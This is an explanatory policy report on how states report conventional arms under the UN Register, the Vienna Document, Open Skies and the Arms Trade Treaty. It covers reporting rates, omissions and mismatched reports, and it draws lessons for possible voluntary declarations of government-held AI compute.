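# What Conventional-Arms Transparency Agreements Predict About Voluntary Reporting of State AI Compute

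## What are arms transparency agreements, and what would it mean to declare state AI compute?

Under arms transparency agreements, states tell one another what weapons and forces they have, report the arms they buy and sell, or let foreign observers in to look. The agreements cover conventional arms, such as tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and warships, but not nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Participating governments keep their weapons but give up some of the secrecy around them. The main examples are the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, the Vienna Document and the Treaty on Open Skies, which all date from the end of the Cold War.

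Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures. These are agreed steps, such as sharing data or inviting observers, that aim to reduce fear and misjudgement between states without limiting their forces. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas traces the modern practice to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to notify one another of major military activities, exchange information about them and admit observers. A conference in Stockholm added provisions for verification in 1986.

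Transparency agreements do not limit states' forces, except that the Vienna Document restricts how often a state may hold very large exercises. Limits on weapons come from a different kind of agreement, such as the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which set legally binding ceilings on equipment. According to the OSCE's *Key documents*, the parties destroyed about 50,000 weapon systems in the treaty's early years.

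### Why rivals share military data

Secrecy about one's own forces has military value, but declaring them can reduce the pressure for an arms race. Suppose a state has 300 tanks, but its neighbour's intelligence service can only estimate that it has between 250 and 600. The neighbour's generals could lose a war by guessing low but would only waste money by guessing high, so they plan for 600 and ask for more tanks. The first state notices the new orders and does the same. Neither government wanted the race, and a declaration of 300 that the neighbour believed would have removed much of the reason for it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) similarly says that governments and analysts use Register data to avoid misreading one another and exaggerating threats.

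A declaration works only if other states believe it. A government that plans to attack has the strongest reason to file a reassuring number, and a weak state may prefer that its rivals overestimate it. Declarations are most useful to a state that has no hostile plans and can let others check its figures.

Shared data also makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999), each state reports the exact peacetime location of its brigade headquarters, giving the others a baseline. A state that plans to add more than 1,000 troops to an active combat unit for more than 21 days must say so in its yearly data or, failing that, as a rule at least 42 days ahead. If another state worries about an unusual movement of forces, it can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. Other states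 can then see that an army massing on a border departs from what its government declared, and they can treat an evasive answer as a warning.

The UN General Assembly created the UN Register in its 1991 resolution *Transparency in Armaments*, citing concern about "excessive and destabilizing arms build-ups" that aggravate tension in a region. The resolution does not forbid any sales. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Register's founders hoped that open figures would prompt early consultations between governments and that public pressure would help restrain irresponsible buyers and sellers.

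### The Register, the Vienna Document and Open Skies

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is open to every state. In a foreword to a UN report on the Register, the Secretary-General called it a "voluntary arms transparency mechanism". The UN General Assembly created it on 9 December 1991 by 150 votes to none, with two abstentions. By 30 April each year, governments report how many weapons in seven categories they imported and exported in the previous calendar year, and name the other country in each transfer. The categories are battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Since 2017, the UN has also requested data on small arms and light weapons, under a formula that diplomats call "7+1" (SIPRI, 2019). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 175 states that have reported at least once,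 which is much easier than reporting every year.

The Vienna Document is an agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which spans Europe, Central Asia and North America. The OSCE's forerunner adopted the first version on 17 November 1990, and the participating states have reissued it four times, most recently as the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011). Every December they send one another a list of their land and air units within an agreed zone, down to the brigade, regiment or air wing, with the number of tanks, guns, aircraft and helicopters in each. They also exchange budgets and plans for new equipment, admit inspectors, and invite observers to exercises. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) describes it as politically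 binding on all 57 states, though Russia stopped applying it in 2022.

Open Skies is the oldest of these ideas and the last to take effect. President Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial observation in 1955 to the Soviet Union, which rejected it. After the Cold War, governments from North America to Russia signed the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) in Helsinki, and it entered into force on 1 January 2002. Each party may fly an unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over the territory of any other, but the parties do not file lists of weapons under the treaty. The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) reproduces the terms, which require every party to accept flights up to a yearly quota. They also bar cameras with a ground resolution better than 30 centimetres, meaning that two objects closer together than that blur into one. Several of the 35 states that ratified the treaty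 have left since 2020.

Only the Register is strictly voluntary. The UN invites states to report, and a state that doesn't report breaks no promise. The Vienna Document is politically binding, which means governments have promised one another to comply, but without a treaty. Open Skies is legally binding, so a party must accept flights for as long as it remains in the treaty. A missing Register report is therefore weak evidence of anything, because the government may be hiding an arms deal or may lack an official with time to fill in the form. A missing Vienna Document return breaks a commitment, and a government that lets this happen has usually decided to accept the diplomatic consequences.

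In practice the boundary is less sharp than in the definitions. Puscas reports that governments have reacted sternly when another state stopped disclosing what it had long disclosed, even where no law required it to. The Register's requests also differ in strength. In the 1991 resolution the General Assembly "calls upon" its members to report transfers, but only "invites" them to add background information on the weapons they hold and the weapons they make.

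### Transfers, stocks and observation

That difference between "calls upon" and "invites" reflects a distinction that matters as much as legal force, which is the kind of transparency a state offers. A state can declare transfers, the weapons that crossed its borders in a given year, or stocks, the weapons it has. It can also allow observation, so that other states need not rely on its word.

| | UN Register | Vienna Document | Open Skies |
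|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of obligation | Voluntary | Politically binding | Legally binding |
| Transfers | Yes, its main purpose | No | No |
| Stocks | By invitation, as background information | Yes, for units within the agreed zone | No |
| Observation | No | Inspections, evaluation visits, observers at exercises | Flights over the parties' territory |

Reports on arms transfers can be checked against each other because the exporter and the importer can both file one. If one state declares that it exported 40 tanks and the buyer declares 25 imports, anyone can see the gap. Comparing one state's declared exports with the other's declared imports in this way is called mirror comparison. Transfer reports miss the weapons that states make for themselves. A country that adds 200 home-built tanks to its army and imports none can truthfully file a nil report, a report that there was nothing to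 declare. A declaration of stocks would include those tanks, but no trading partner holds a matching record, so other states must trust the owner or send someone to count.

The drafters knew about this gap. An amendment in the UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1991), put before delegates that November, would have added production, stockpiles and transfers of armaments technology to the Register on the same footing as arms transfers. The Assembly settled for the invitation. It referred the question of openness about "high technology with military applications" to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva. So when governments set up the Register, they faced a question similar to the one AI chips now raise, and chose to leave such technology out.

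Europe went further by combining methods. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx, 2012) describes the Vienna Document, Open Skies and the treaty on conventional forces as complementary and mutually reinforcing. A state could read a neighbour's list of brigades, send inspectors to one of them and photograph the barracks from the air. Within the Register, a reader can check a state's report only against its trading partner's report.

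### What state AI compute is, and what a declaration would look like

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best known are graphics processors made by the American company Nvidia. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that provide the electricity, cooling and internal networks the chips need.

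Chips differ so much in power that a bare count says little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, of the same total computing power. For each type of chip the sum is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (computing power of one such chip ÷ computing power of one H100)

A hall with 10,000 chips of half the H100's computing power and 4,000 chips of twice its power holds 5,000 + 8,000 = 13,000 H100-equivalents. The ratio depends on which kind of arithmetic the analyst measures, and the unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect what the hardware can do. Two governments with identical halls could honestly declare different totals unless they first agreed on a conversion table. Arms negotiators handled a similar problem by setting thresholds. The Register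 defines a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and having a gun of at least 75 millimetres. Under this definition, an old tank and a modern one still count as one each.

State AI compute, also called sovereign AI compute, means the AI chips and data centres that a government, including its military and intelligence services, owns, operates or reserves for its own use. This includes a supercomputer in a national laboratory and commercial cloud servers that a defence ministry has reserved under contract, but not the chips that the same cloud company rents to banks and start-ups. Some people also use "sovereign" more loosely for any data centre on national soil, whoever owns it, and a government that declared under that definition would report a much larger figure.

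A declaration is a statement by a state, to other states or to the public, of what it holds, transfers or plans. For state AI compute, a single entry might look like this one, from an invented country called Norland:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator | Norland Ministry of Defence |
| Site | Eastmere data centre, Eastmere |
| Number of chips | 12,000 AI chips (18,000 H100-equivalents) |
| Date | Holdings as of 1 January 2026 |

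This is a declaration of stocks. It most closely resembles an entry in the Vienna Document's yearly exchange, where a state names a unit, gives the location of its headquarters and lists its equipment as of 1 January. A report on transfers would contain different facts about the same hardware, such as the number of chips imported from a particular country in 2025. Readers could confirm that number from the exporter's report, but they could not learn from it that the chips went to the defence ministry or are in Eastmere. Observation would mean foreign inspectors counting the chips in the hall.

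Norland's entry also covers only a capability, the number of chips at Eastmere. Confidence-building measures can address capabilities or behaviour, a distinction Puscas takes from UN work on outer space. The entry would be the same whether the ministry used the chips to plan fuel deliveries, break codes or select targets. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, instead considers how measures like those in the Vienna Document could make military uses of AI more transparent and predictable. When Puscas wrote, she found growing support for confidence-building measures on AI, but no advanced multilateral discussion of what they would contain.

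The compute entry would name an operator and a location, which is roughly the level of detail in the Vienna Document, but filing it would be voluntary, as it is with the UN Register. No conventional-arms agreement has combined that much detail with voluntary reporting. European states accepted the detail as a mutual commitment backed by inspections. The UN could only request reports, and it asked for national totals of imports and exports, with stocks optional. The optional reporting of stocks is the nearest match to the compute entry, so states' response to it is probably better evidence about compute than their more often quoted record on transfers.

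Suppose governments were invited to file entries like Norland's every year, but nobody could force them to. How many would file, and which ones? How much of the world's state AI compute would the filings cover? Would the same governments still be filing ten years later, or after the first serious crisis between them?

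## How does the UN Register of Conventional Arms work, and how many states report to it?

The Register grew out of the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 with an army that relied mostly on imported weapons, and the coalition that drove it out included France, which had sold Iraq combat aircraft. At the time, no international body collected official figures on arms sales from all the suppliers. The UN General Assembly created a public record of these sales in 1991 through resolution 46/36 L. States filed their first reports in 1993, on weapons transferred in 1992.

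The Register is legally a standing request from the General Assembly, which now renews it every three years. A state takes part only as long as it keeps sending in the form.

### The yearly cycle

Each reporting cycle of the Register (UNROCA) begins with a letter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) to every member state's mission in New York. The current letter, *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), is dated 18 February 2026 and asks for data on transfers made in 2025. Governments have until 31 May, a month longer than the 1991 resolution gave them. An official logs in to a secure website with the country's password and fills in a form, or emails a completed one to UNODA.

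UNODA then puts the reports in a public online database. The Register has no private option, so journalists, rivals and a state's own parliament can read anything the state files there. The Secretary-General has also compiled the reports into a yearly document, including a 157-page one published in July 2025 (United Nations, 2025). In its letter, UNODA says that for 2026 it will publish the reports only through the database, and it links this to the UN's current reform programme.

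UNODA also wants governments that traded no weapons to file a nil report, so that readers can tell them apart from governments that didn't respond. A government that expects to trade no major weapons for the next three years can tick a box to make its nil report a rolling one, which covers all three years.

Missing the deadline carries no penalty, and UNODA accepts reports years late. Late reporting is a long-standing practice. For example, UNODA lists six addenda to the Secretary-General's 1999 report, the last from 2000. The number of reports for a given year therefore keeps growing long after the year ends, and two reliable sources can give different totals.

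### What states report

The form has a section for each of the seven categories of major weapons, from tanks to missiles. Another section, the "plus one", covers small arms and light weapons, such as pistols, assault rifles, portable anti-tank launchers and small mortars. Armed drones count as combat aircraft or, if they have rotors, as attack helicopters.

The list has changed slowly. Drones with rotors are a recent addition, proposed by a group of government experts in 2022. Small arms are not among the seven categories because the Assembly's request for them is weaker. In its latest resolution, the Assembly "calls upon" members to report transfers in the seven categories, but says only that it is important for states "in a position to do so" to report small arms.

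States can also report the weapons they hold and the weapons they buy from their own factories. The Assembly's request for this information is weaker still, and few governments respond. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that only four states included purchases from national production in the reports they filed in 2022. This is a discouraging sign for voluntary reporting of the AI chips that governments hold.

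Actual reports vary from almost nothing to long tables. The list below describes four of the reports that states filed for 2024, as summarised by Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, a study for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington:

| State | Contents of its Register report for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cyprus | Nil for exports and nil for imports |
| Latvia | Imports of small arms and light weapons |
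| China | Exports of major weapons |
| Brazil | Exports of major weapons and small arms; imports of major weapons, small arms and light weapons |

Each line of a report gives a category, a number of items and the other country involved, with room for a description and comments. Governments don't always use the columns as intended. In its 2024 figures, which it allowed the UN to reuse for the Register, Portugal left the importing country blank for major weapons and wrote in the comments beside each entry that the weapons were a donation to Ukraine. A person can easily understand this, but a program that adds up exports by destination would miss these transfers.

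### From 120 reports to 40, and part of the way back

Around 2002, more than 120 states reported each year, close to two-thirds of the UN's members at the time. UNIDIR found that only 40 states, 21 per cent of the membership, had reported on their 2021 transfers by the end of August 2022. That would have been the lowest level in the Register's history if no more reports had arrived.

More reports did arrive. In August 2026 the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty, a separate agreement that regulates arms sales, counted the Register reports for each of the last five years. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) gives two figures for each year, the number of reports in the online database and the small number that appear only on UNODA's website. The right-hand column below adds them together. The middle column gives earlier counts from UNIDIR for 2021, UNODA's disarmament yearbook for 2022 and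 2023, and Stohl and Bramlett for 2024.

| Year of the transfers | Earlier count | Count on 23 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 (end of August 2022) | 65 |
| 2022 | 74 (2023 cycle) | 79 |
| 2023 | 65 (2024 cycle) | 72 |
| 2024 | 68 (5 October 2025) | 76 |
| 2025 | – | 72 |

The newest figure is 72 reports for 2025, or 37 per cent of the UN's 193 members. The safest way to judge the trend is to compare counts taken equally long after each year's deadline. Less than three months after the deadline, the Register had 40 reports in 2022 and 72 in 2026. Reporting has improved, but it is still only about 60 per cent of its level in the early 2000s.

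Because some states report late, comparing a recent count with an older one can show a false decline. The yearbook reported a fall from 74 states in 2023 to 65 in 2024. UNODA's letter of February 2026 put the 2024 figure at 71, and the latest count for the same transfers is 72, so late reports explain part of the drop. There was still a smaller fall, from 79 states for 2022 to 72 for 2024.

Of the 175 states that UNODA counts as having reported at least once, roughly a hundred did not report for 2025, even though they know how the Register works and have at some point agreed to use it.

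### Why the same report can count twice

Much of the recovery in reporting comes from a box on the Arms Trade Treaty's annual report form. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2013, and it is legally binding on its 118 parties. Each party must report its arms exports and imports to the treaty's secretariat by 31 May each year, the same deadline as the Register's. The contents of the two reports overlap heavily, so many officials were entering the same numbers twice. In 2021 the parties added a box to the treaty's form that governments can tick to let UNODA use the report for the Register as well. A government that ticks it doesn't have to report to the Register separately. The treaty secretariat sends the reports to UNODA in batches, and UNODA adds them to the Register.

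States first used the tick-box in 2022, for their 2021 transfers. When UNIDIR counted 40 Register reports that summer, UNODA had not yet processed the reports of 18 states that had ticked it. If none of the 18 had already filed separately, adding them would have raised the total to 58 without any government reporting new figures. The total for 2021 has since reached 65, and 31 states have cleared their treaty reports for reuse. The 25 extra reports could therefore all have come through the tick-box, although some states probably just filed late.

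Use of the box has grown since then. According to Nijs, states cleared 35 treaty reports for 2022, and 41 for each of the three years after that. Subtracting these from the totals gives a rough minimum for the number of states that reported to the Register by their own effort:

states reporting directly ≥ Register reports − treaty reports cleared for reuse

For 2021 this gives 65 − 31 = 34, and for 2025 it gives 72 − 41 = 31. These are minimums, because a government can tick the box and also file directly, and some may have done both. But they give no evidence that more states are filling in the Register's own form. The expert group that reviewed the Register in 2025 similarly wrote, in a passage that Stohl and Bramlett quote, that "a sizeable proportion of the submissions" for 2021 to 2023 had come through the treaty's secretariat. It saw the effect most clearly in Africa and in Latin America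 and the Caribbean, where few states had reported in the 2010s.

UNODA also published a step-by-step guide and, with UNIDIR, began training officials online, adding sessions in French and Spanish in 2025. Stohl and Bramlett credit both the tick-box and this outreach, but their figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

How much of the recovery is new information? Stohl and Bramlett name every state that had filed a Register report for 2024 by 5 October 2025, and they also name the states whose treaty reports were public and those that had ticked the box. Sorting the 68 states by these lists gives the following:

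| Situation of the state | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Public treaty report, with the box ticked | 35 |
| Public treaty report, with the box not ticked | 12 |
| Treaty report closed to the public | 10 |
| Party to the treaty, but no treaty report filed | 5 |
| Not a party to the treaty | 6 |

The 47 states in the first two rows had already published a report on the same year's arms trade elsewhere. Their Register reports make the data easier to find and compare, but probably add little new public information. The other 21 states, just under a third of the total, did add new information. They include Ukraine, Israel and Türkiye, which are not parties to the treaty, and Lebanon and San Marino, which are parties but had never filed a treaty report.

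The treaty lets a government restrict its report to other parties. Ten states, including Brazil, China and Slovakia, did so but published figures through the Register. A state can also tick the box on a restricted treaty report, which makes the data public through reuse. The tick-box therefore sometimes adds to openness, but 21 is a generous estimate of the new disclosure because some of those states would have reported anyway.

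The right-hand column of the earlier table is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary reporting than it looks. The Register has recovered largely by reusing reports made under a legally binding treaty. For 2025 it has 72 reports to the treaty's 70, but 41 of the treaty's reports were available to copy. No treaty obliges governments to report their AI chips to one another, so a compute register would start without ready-made reports.

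Ticking the box does not immediately add a state's report to the Register. Malta allowed its 2024 treaty report to be reused there, but was still missing from the Register when Stohl and Bramlett counted in October 2025.

### Few states, most of the trade

The figures so far are reporting rates, which count every state equally. Coverage, the share of arms exports that states declare, can be very different because a handful of countries sell most of the world's weapons. Suppose ten states export 100 tanks in a year, and two of them export 95. If only those two report, the reporting rate is 20 per cent and coverage is 95 per cent. If only the other eight report, the rate is 80 per cent and coverage is 5 per cent.

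In 2022, when participation looked worst, UNIDIR found that all 20 of the largest arms exporters of 2012 to 2021 had published export data through either the Register or the Arms Trade Treaty. Only a handful of them had published such figures 30 years earlier. SIPRI estimates that those 20 account for 98 per cent of the volume of international arms transfers. UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90 per cent of the world's arms trade by volume, based on the "relatively consistent reporting" of the largest exporters.

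Both estimates describe what the large exporters have tended to do, so they may not hold for a particular year. UNIDIR's 20 can include a country because of its past reports, even if it no longer files them. As of October 2025, the named list for 2024 did not include the United States, Russia or France, which are all among the largest exporters. The 90 per cent figure is therefore hard to believe for the 2024 data available at that time.

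Some of the missing trade would still appear in the buyers' reports. Ukraine filed for 2024, and if it listed its imports in full, its report would include some of what the three had sent it. Some of the gaps may also close as late reports arrive. France, for instance, filed its treaty report for 2023 more than four months after the deadline. But when coverage depends on a few large reporters, it can drop sharply if one of them stops reporting, even though the number of reports falls by only one.

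Coverage here also refers to transfers between countries. UNIDIR notes that a growing number of buyers assemble weapons at home under licence, and governments don't report these weapons as transfers.

### The expert review of 2025 and the resolution that followed

Every three years the UN Secretary-General appoints a group of government experts to review the Register, which has no other regular way to change its rules. The membership of these groups shows which countries once thought the Register worth shaping. The 2019 group had members from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and met in three sessions over four months, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts Concludes Its Work* (2019).

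The latest group's report appeared in July 2025 as a note by the Secretary-General (UN document A/80/121). The group credited the tick-box and also recommended that states name the designation, model or type of the weapons they transfer. UNIDIR's *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (2026) explains that reporting by category alone can hide large differences in capability. A count of AI chips that doesn't identify their models has the same weakness.

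The General Assembly responded on 1 December 2025 with resolution 80/28, "Transparency in armaments". According to UNODA's letter, which reproduces the main provisions, the Assembly decided to adapt the Register's scope in line with the 2025 recommendations. It again called for reports by 31 May, including nil and rolling nil reports, "with a view to achieving universal participation". It kept small arms under the "seven plus one" formula, under which states report them if they are in a position to do so.

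It also kept holdings and national production as data that states may "voluntarily provide". UNIDIR wrote in 2022 that every expert group since 1994 had considered giving purchases from national production a higher status, but that the only change any group had recommended was a new form for states that chose to report them. A country that imports its tanks is therefore still under more pressure to declare them than a country that makes its own. In more than thirty years of reviews, governments have not agreed to remove this advantage for arms producers, many of which are among the most powerful states.

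### The United States, Russia and China

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The memorandum, published in full in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the UN Register of Conventional Arms among them. It describes participation in the listed bodies as contrary to American interests but gives no separate reason for any of them, so it is unclear whether the administration objected to the Register in particular.

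For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The Register has no membership to give up, so in practice withdrawal can only mean that the United States stops filing reports and stops helping to run the system. A state leaving a treaty usually has to notify the other parties and wait out a notice period, but the United States had nobody to notify and broke no promise. A later president could resume reporting without negotiation and file reports for the missing years, since UNODA accepts late reports.

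The United States had not filed its report for 2024 by October 2025, three months before the January memorandum. It might simply have been late, but the memorandum cannot entirely explain the latest American absence.

Russia was missing from the same list and had evidently sent no numbers for the year, yet its delegate praised the Register later that month. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), held on 24 October, he called it one of the key mechanisms for transparency and international security. He was sceptical of widening its scope and complained that some had used it for purposes outside that scope, such as defining arms embargoes.

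This inference is uncertain, though. Singapore was also absent from the list of 5 October, even though it told the same meeting that it had reported regularly since 1993. Singapore's report was most likely late, and Russia's could in principle have been late too. The number of reports for 2024 has grown by eight since 5 October.

China did file for 2024, declaring exports of major weapons. It keeps its Arms Trade Treaty report closed, so of the two systems, only the Register makes its declared figures public. For 2025 transfers, Nijs gives totals without country names, so it is unclear whether any of the three has reported this year.

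## What do states leave out of the arms reports they file?

Selective reporting means filing a report that leaves out some categories, quantities, partners or years. Such a report counts the same as a complete one in the Register's participation figures. The Register is voluntary, so officials can leave things out without breaking a promise. Governments also omit information from their reports under the Arms Trade Treaty, even though the treaty legally obliges them to report.

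### Categories, numbers, partners and years

Some governments omit a whole class of weapons or one side of the trade. The United Kingdom was among the ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s, but Stohl and Bramlett found that it declared no arms imports under the Arms Trade Treaty for any year from 2015 to 2021. SIPRI (2015) reviewed the Register reports for 2014 and noted that Britain had never declared any Storm Shadow cruise missiles for Saudi Arabia, although the British arms company BAE Systems had openly reported deliveries.

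A long report can also contain little important information. Britain's Register report for 2014 had 35 export entries, and SIPRI judged that only two of them had any military or political significance. Most of the others were old warships sold for scrap, or aircraft and armoured vehicles from the 1940s and 1950s sold to museums and collectors.

Some governments name the weapon and the partner but withhold the number, most often for missiles. Siemon Wezeman of SIPRI gives several examples in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (2019). China declared exports to Pakistan in the category of missiles and launchers but wrote "Not declared" instead of the number. Sweden described its missile system precisely but marked the number "Classified". Australia wrote "Not declared" for its imports from the United States in the same category, but the United States reported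 the number as four.

Wezeman's explanation is that missiles are ammunition. The number of launchers or aircraft a country has shows roughly what it can do on the first day of a war, but the number of missiles shows how long it can keep fighting, so governments guard that number more closely.

Governments also leave out their trading partners. Italy had named recipients in earlier years, but its report for 2017 gave only total exports in each category. Iceland has given only numbers of items in every report it has made to the Arms Trade Treaty. For 2024, Norway wrote that several of its exports of major weapons went to "multiple states". A government worried about a neighbour's build-up learns almost nothing from such an entry, because it needs to know who bought the weapons.

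Some governments report for several years and then stop. Israel was once the only country in the Middle East that reported every year, but it had stopped by 2013. It reported again for 2024. India and Pakistan both skipped 2013. India reported for 2014, but Pakistan had not done so by September 2015. Saudi Arabia, the largest importer in its region, had never reported by then. Qatar did report for 2013, but stated only that it was not seeking to stockpile surplus weapons. In the same period it announced much larger arms purchases than it had made before.

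Gaps like these are most common where neighbours have most reason to worry. Wezeman found that only three of the ten largest arms importers of 2013 to 2017 reported for 2017, while nine of the ten largest exporters did. The ten importers took 52 per cent of the world's imports of major arms over those five years, and the three that reported took 20 per cent. States that are willing to report don't always do so. SIPRI (2024) describes South East Asian states as willing to take part in the Register, but Singapore was the only one of them that had reported for 2014 when SIPRI checked.

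### Private reports and withheld information

Unlike the Register, the Arms Trade Treaty allows private reports, which only other parties and the treaty's secretariat may read. The treaty's report form also includes a question on whether the government has withheld commercially sensitive or national security information, so many governments state openly that their reports are incomplete. This makes the treaty's reports on 2024 transfers the best-measured evidence on selective reporting. The table uses figures Stohl and Bramlett collected up to 5 October 2025.

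| Treaty reports on 2024 transfers | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Obliged to report | 113 |
| Reported | 72 |
| Reported privately | 22 |
| Reported publicly and said they had withheld information | 15 |
| Reported publicly and did not say they had withheld anything | 35 |

Fewer than a third of the states legally required to report had filed a public report with no declared gaps. The treaty explicitly allows states to report privately, as 22 did, and to withhold information, as 15 did. In this respect, the binding treaty allows more secrecy than the voluntary Register.

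The share of private reports rose from 7 per cent for 2015 transfers to 34 per cent for 2020 transfers, and has since stayed near 30 per cent. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (July 2026) put the share at 31 per cent and described a renewed rise. Finland and Greece went back to public reports in 2025, while Paraguay, which had reported publicly for four earlier years, made its new reports private.

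A private report can still reassure the governments allowed to read it, but some neighbours don't have access. Georgia reported privately for 2024 and had filed nothing with the Register by October 2025. Bulgaria can read Georgia's report because it is a party to the treaty, but Türkiye, which borders Georgia, has not joined and cannot read it.

The ten private reporters that published figures for the same year through the Register were Albania, Brazil, China, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania, Mauritius, Paraguay, Senegal and Slovakia. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some governments do this to hide their small arms exports, since the treaty requires data on small arms and the Register only requests it. That could explain China, which declared only exports of major weapons to the Register, but not Brazil, Lithuania or Slovakia, which all published their small arms exports there. Cyprus kept its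 treaty report private but told the Register that it had no imports or exports. Habit probably explains some of these choices better than secrecy does. The other twelve private reporters published nothing through either system.

At least five of the 15 governments that withheld information left out data on weapons for Ukraine. Belgium didn't give the number of Sidewinder air-to-air missiles it sent. The Netherlands withheld the numbers of its F-16 combat aircraft, air defence missile systems and heavy machine guns. Australia and Denmark left the number blank in at least one entry, though Australia gave the value of the armed drones it sent. Poland left its donations to Ukraine out of its report and noted the omission there.

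These governments had an obvious reason to withhold exact figures, since Russia could have used them to estimate what Ukraine had left. Readers could also see from the notes and blanks that something was missing. But the case is discouraging for anyone who hopes declarations will keep working in a crisis, because these governments are not usually secretive. When the 2026 edition of the Arms Trade Treaty Monitor, a yearly assessment by the campaign group Control Arms, came out in August, one of its researchers named the Netherlands and Poland among the world's most transparent reporters.

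Her remark appears in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), along with the test that the Monitor applies. To count as "meaningfully transparent", a government must:

- publish its report
- break the figures down by type of weapon
- name its trading partners
- say whether the figures are for authorised or actual transfers
- give the number or value of the items

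Only 26 states, or 23 per cent of those obliged to report, met all five conditions for 2024. That was the lowest share the Monitor has recorded, down from almost half for 2015. The conditions don't require a report to be complete, so a government can meet them while leaving out its most sensitive transfers.

The fall is partly due to new parties that don't report at all. Of the 77 states that had filed by the Monitor's later cut-off date, about a third passed. However, Control Arms (2026) told the treaty's annual conference that more states than the year before had broken down their figures by weapon type and distinguished authorised from actual transfers.

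### Comparing the two sides of a sale

Comparing an exporter's report with the importer's can expose some of these gaps. For example, Poland filed a report for 2024 but kept its imports of heavy weapons secret. South Korea declared its exports to Poland. According to Defence24, a Polish defence news site, these included 84 K2 tanks for 2022 to 2024, of which 10 were for 2022 and 18 for 2023, leaving 56 for 2024. They also included 112 K9 howitzers, a type of mobile artillery, of which 42 were for 2022 and 2023, leaving 70 for 2024.

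| Transfers in 2024 | South Korea's declared exports to Poland | Poland's declared imports from South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| K2 tanks | 56 | Classified |
| K9 howitzers | 70 | Classified |

Poland classified the number of tanks it received, but anyone can learn the rough figure from the Register because South Korea reported its side of the transfer. Without Poland's figure, though, nobody can check whether South Korea's is right. In its treaty report for 2024, South Korea listed the major weapons it had authorised for export, rather than those it had delivered, and it ticked the box that lets the UN reuse the report for the Register. The 56 tanks may therefore be the number South Korea authorised, which could be more than the number that reached Poland.

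Poland's report also fills gaps in its suppliers' reports. Poland declared imports of 192 Carl Gustaf recoilless rifles from Sweden and 3,504 M72 light anti-tank weapons from Norway. In their own treaty reports, Sweden withheld the number and value of its small arms and light weapons exports as classified, and Norway listed many of its exports of these weapons under "multiple states".

Even when the exporter and the importer both file reports, their reports seldom match. SIPRI's 2015 review looked at 50 such cases. The numbers were identical in five and different in six. In the other 39, only one government had declared the transfer.

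Wezeman repeated the exercise for 2017 and accepted numbers up to 25 per cent apart as a match. Exporters had declared 81 transfers to countries that also reported, and 20 of these (25 per cent) matched an entry by the importer. Importers had declared 53 transfers from countries that also reported, and 20 of these (38 per cent) matched an entry by the exporter. He could not compare half of all the exporters' entries because the buyer had not reported. For example, the U.S. Department of State's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* for 2017 lists seven M1A1 tanks for Egypt, which filed no report for that year.

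These results look damning, but governments can disagree without hiding anything. The most common innocent causes are easy to describe:

- **Authorised and actual transfers.** Britain declared eight Typhoon combat aircraft for Saudi Arabia in 2014, while BAE Systems, which produces the aircraft, said it had delivered 11. The British government explained that it reports a yearly average based on export licences that last several years.
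- **Dates.** The United States handed several F-16 combat aircraft over to Iraq in 2014, but they flew to Iraq in 2015. The two governments could reasonably put them in different years.
- **Definitions.** The United States doesn't count weapons that it leases or lends, because it still owns them. The countries that receive them often report them as imports.
- **Record-keeping.** Paraguay told the treaty's working group that it struggles to keep its administrative and customs data consistent. Defence24 found that Poland's export figures for 2023 differed between its foreign ministry's report and the data it sent to the UN.

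Suppose an exporter authorises the sale of 50 tanks in 2024 and ships 30 of them that December, and they arrive in January 2025. If the exporter reports authorisations and the importer reports arrivals, the exporter will report 50 tanks for 2024 and none for 2025, while the importer will report none for 2024 and 30 for 2025. The reports differ in both years even though both governments told the truth, so the share of mismatches can't be used to estimate how much governments conceal.

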